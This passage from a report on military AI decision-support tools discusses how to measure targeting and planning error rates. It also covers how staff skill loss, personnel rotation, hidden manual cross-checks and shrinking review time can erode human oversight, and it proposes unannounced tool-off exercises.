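If an officer proposed the site before Maven existed, AI didn't find it but may have moved it up the list. If reviewers spent ten minutes on such targets before the war and one minute during it, the faster review is a plausible contributing cause, whoever proposed the target.

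To estimate how often such errors happen, the analyst would draw a random sample of target files from the whole campaign rather than rely on one strike. If 300 files contained no dangerously old entry, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent, but 1 percent of 13,000 strikes is 130. The analyst would also need a sample from an earlier campaign without Maven to find out whether such errors had become more or less common.

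The corps can keep the same records for its own tool. If a brigade drives onto a bridge that can't carry its tanks, the log should show whether the weight limit came from an old map, the language model or an officer.

### How the staff itself changes

Wilbanks and Chappell warn of overreliance and lost skill as armed forces adopt AI. Lost skill is hard to notice while the tool works. In the planted-error test, the planners were right 80 percent of the time on their own and 91.5 percent with the module. Suppose they practise less, and their own accuracy falls to 70 percent. If they accept advice as before, the team's accuracy only falls to just under 91 percent:

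0.90 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95) + 0.10 × (0.70 × 0.30) = 90.75 percent

The staff won't notice a loss of less than one percentage point. But if the module fails during a battle, the planners will be right 70 percent of the time instead of 80.

Postings can also leave a tool's users outside the terms of its approval. The supply module's intended-use statement requires its users to be officers who have planned resupply by hand. If a third of the officers leave each year, and their replacements have only ever planned with the module, 44 percent of the staff will meet that condition after two years (⅔ × ⅔). The approval will then no longer cover most of the users, even though the software hasn't changed.

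Cross-checks can disappear without anyone deciding to stop them. Alderson distinguishes how managers imagine work from how people do it, and notes that the adaptations that keep a system running also hide its weaknesses. For example, a sergeant may phone the battalions every evening and correct their stock reports before the module reads them. The module looks accurate until the sergeant moves to another post. An analyst who watches the staff can discover the calls and make them part of the procedure.

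Faster drafting may also leave less time for checking. Alderson warns that people expect AI to save time but find that it intensifies their work. If a commander asks for six courses of action instead of three because the module drafts them quickly, reviewers with three hours can spend only 30 minutes on each instead of an hour. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch fears that the protection of civilians will similarly weaken as states come to accept less human judgement. The corps can use its log to see whether checking times are falling. If reviewers needed 30 minutes to catch planted errors in an earlier test but now spend ten minutes on each check, the analyst should repeat the test with a ten-minute limit.

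Switching the tool off is the best way to measure what the staff can still do alone. Once a quarter, without warning, the analyst disables both modules for a day of an exercise. The staff makes its truck schedules and courses of action by hand, and observers record the hours, the mistakes, and the information that nobody could find without the tool. Alderson cites an old irony of automation, that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. A headquarters staff is likely to face those remaining tasks when the network is down or the enemy has corrupted the data, so some exercises should include both conditions. If a schedule that once took six hours by hand now takes nine, the chief of staff has to order more practice or reconsider the approval, which assumed that the staff could still do the job in six.
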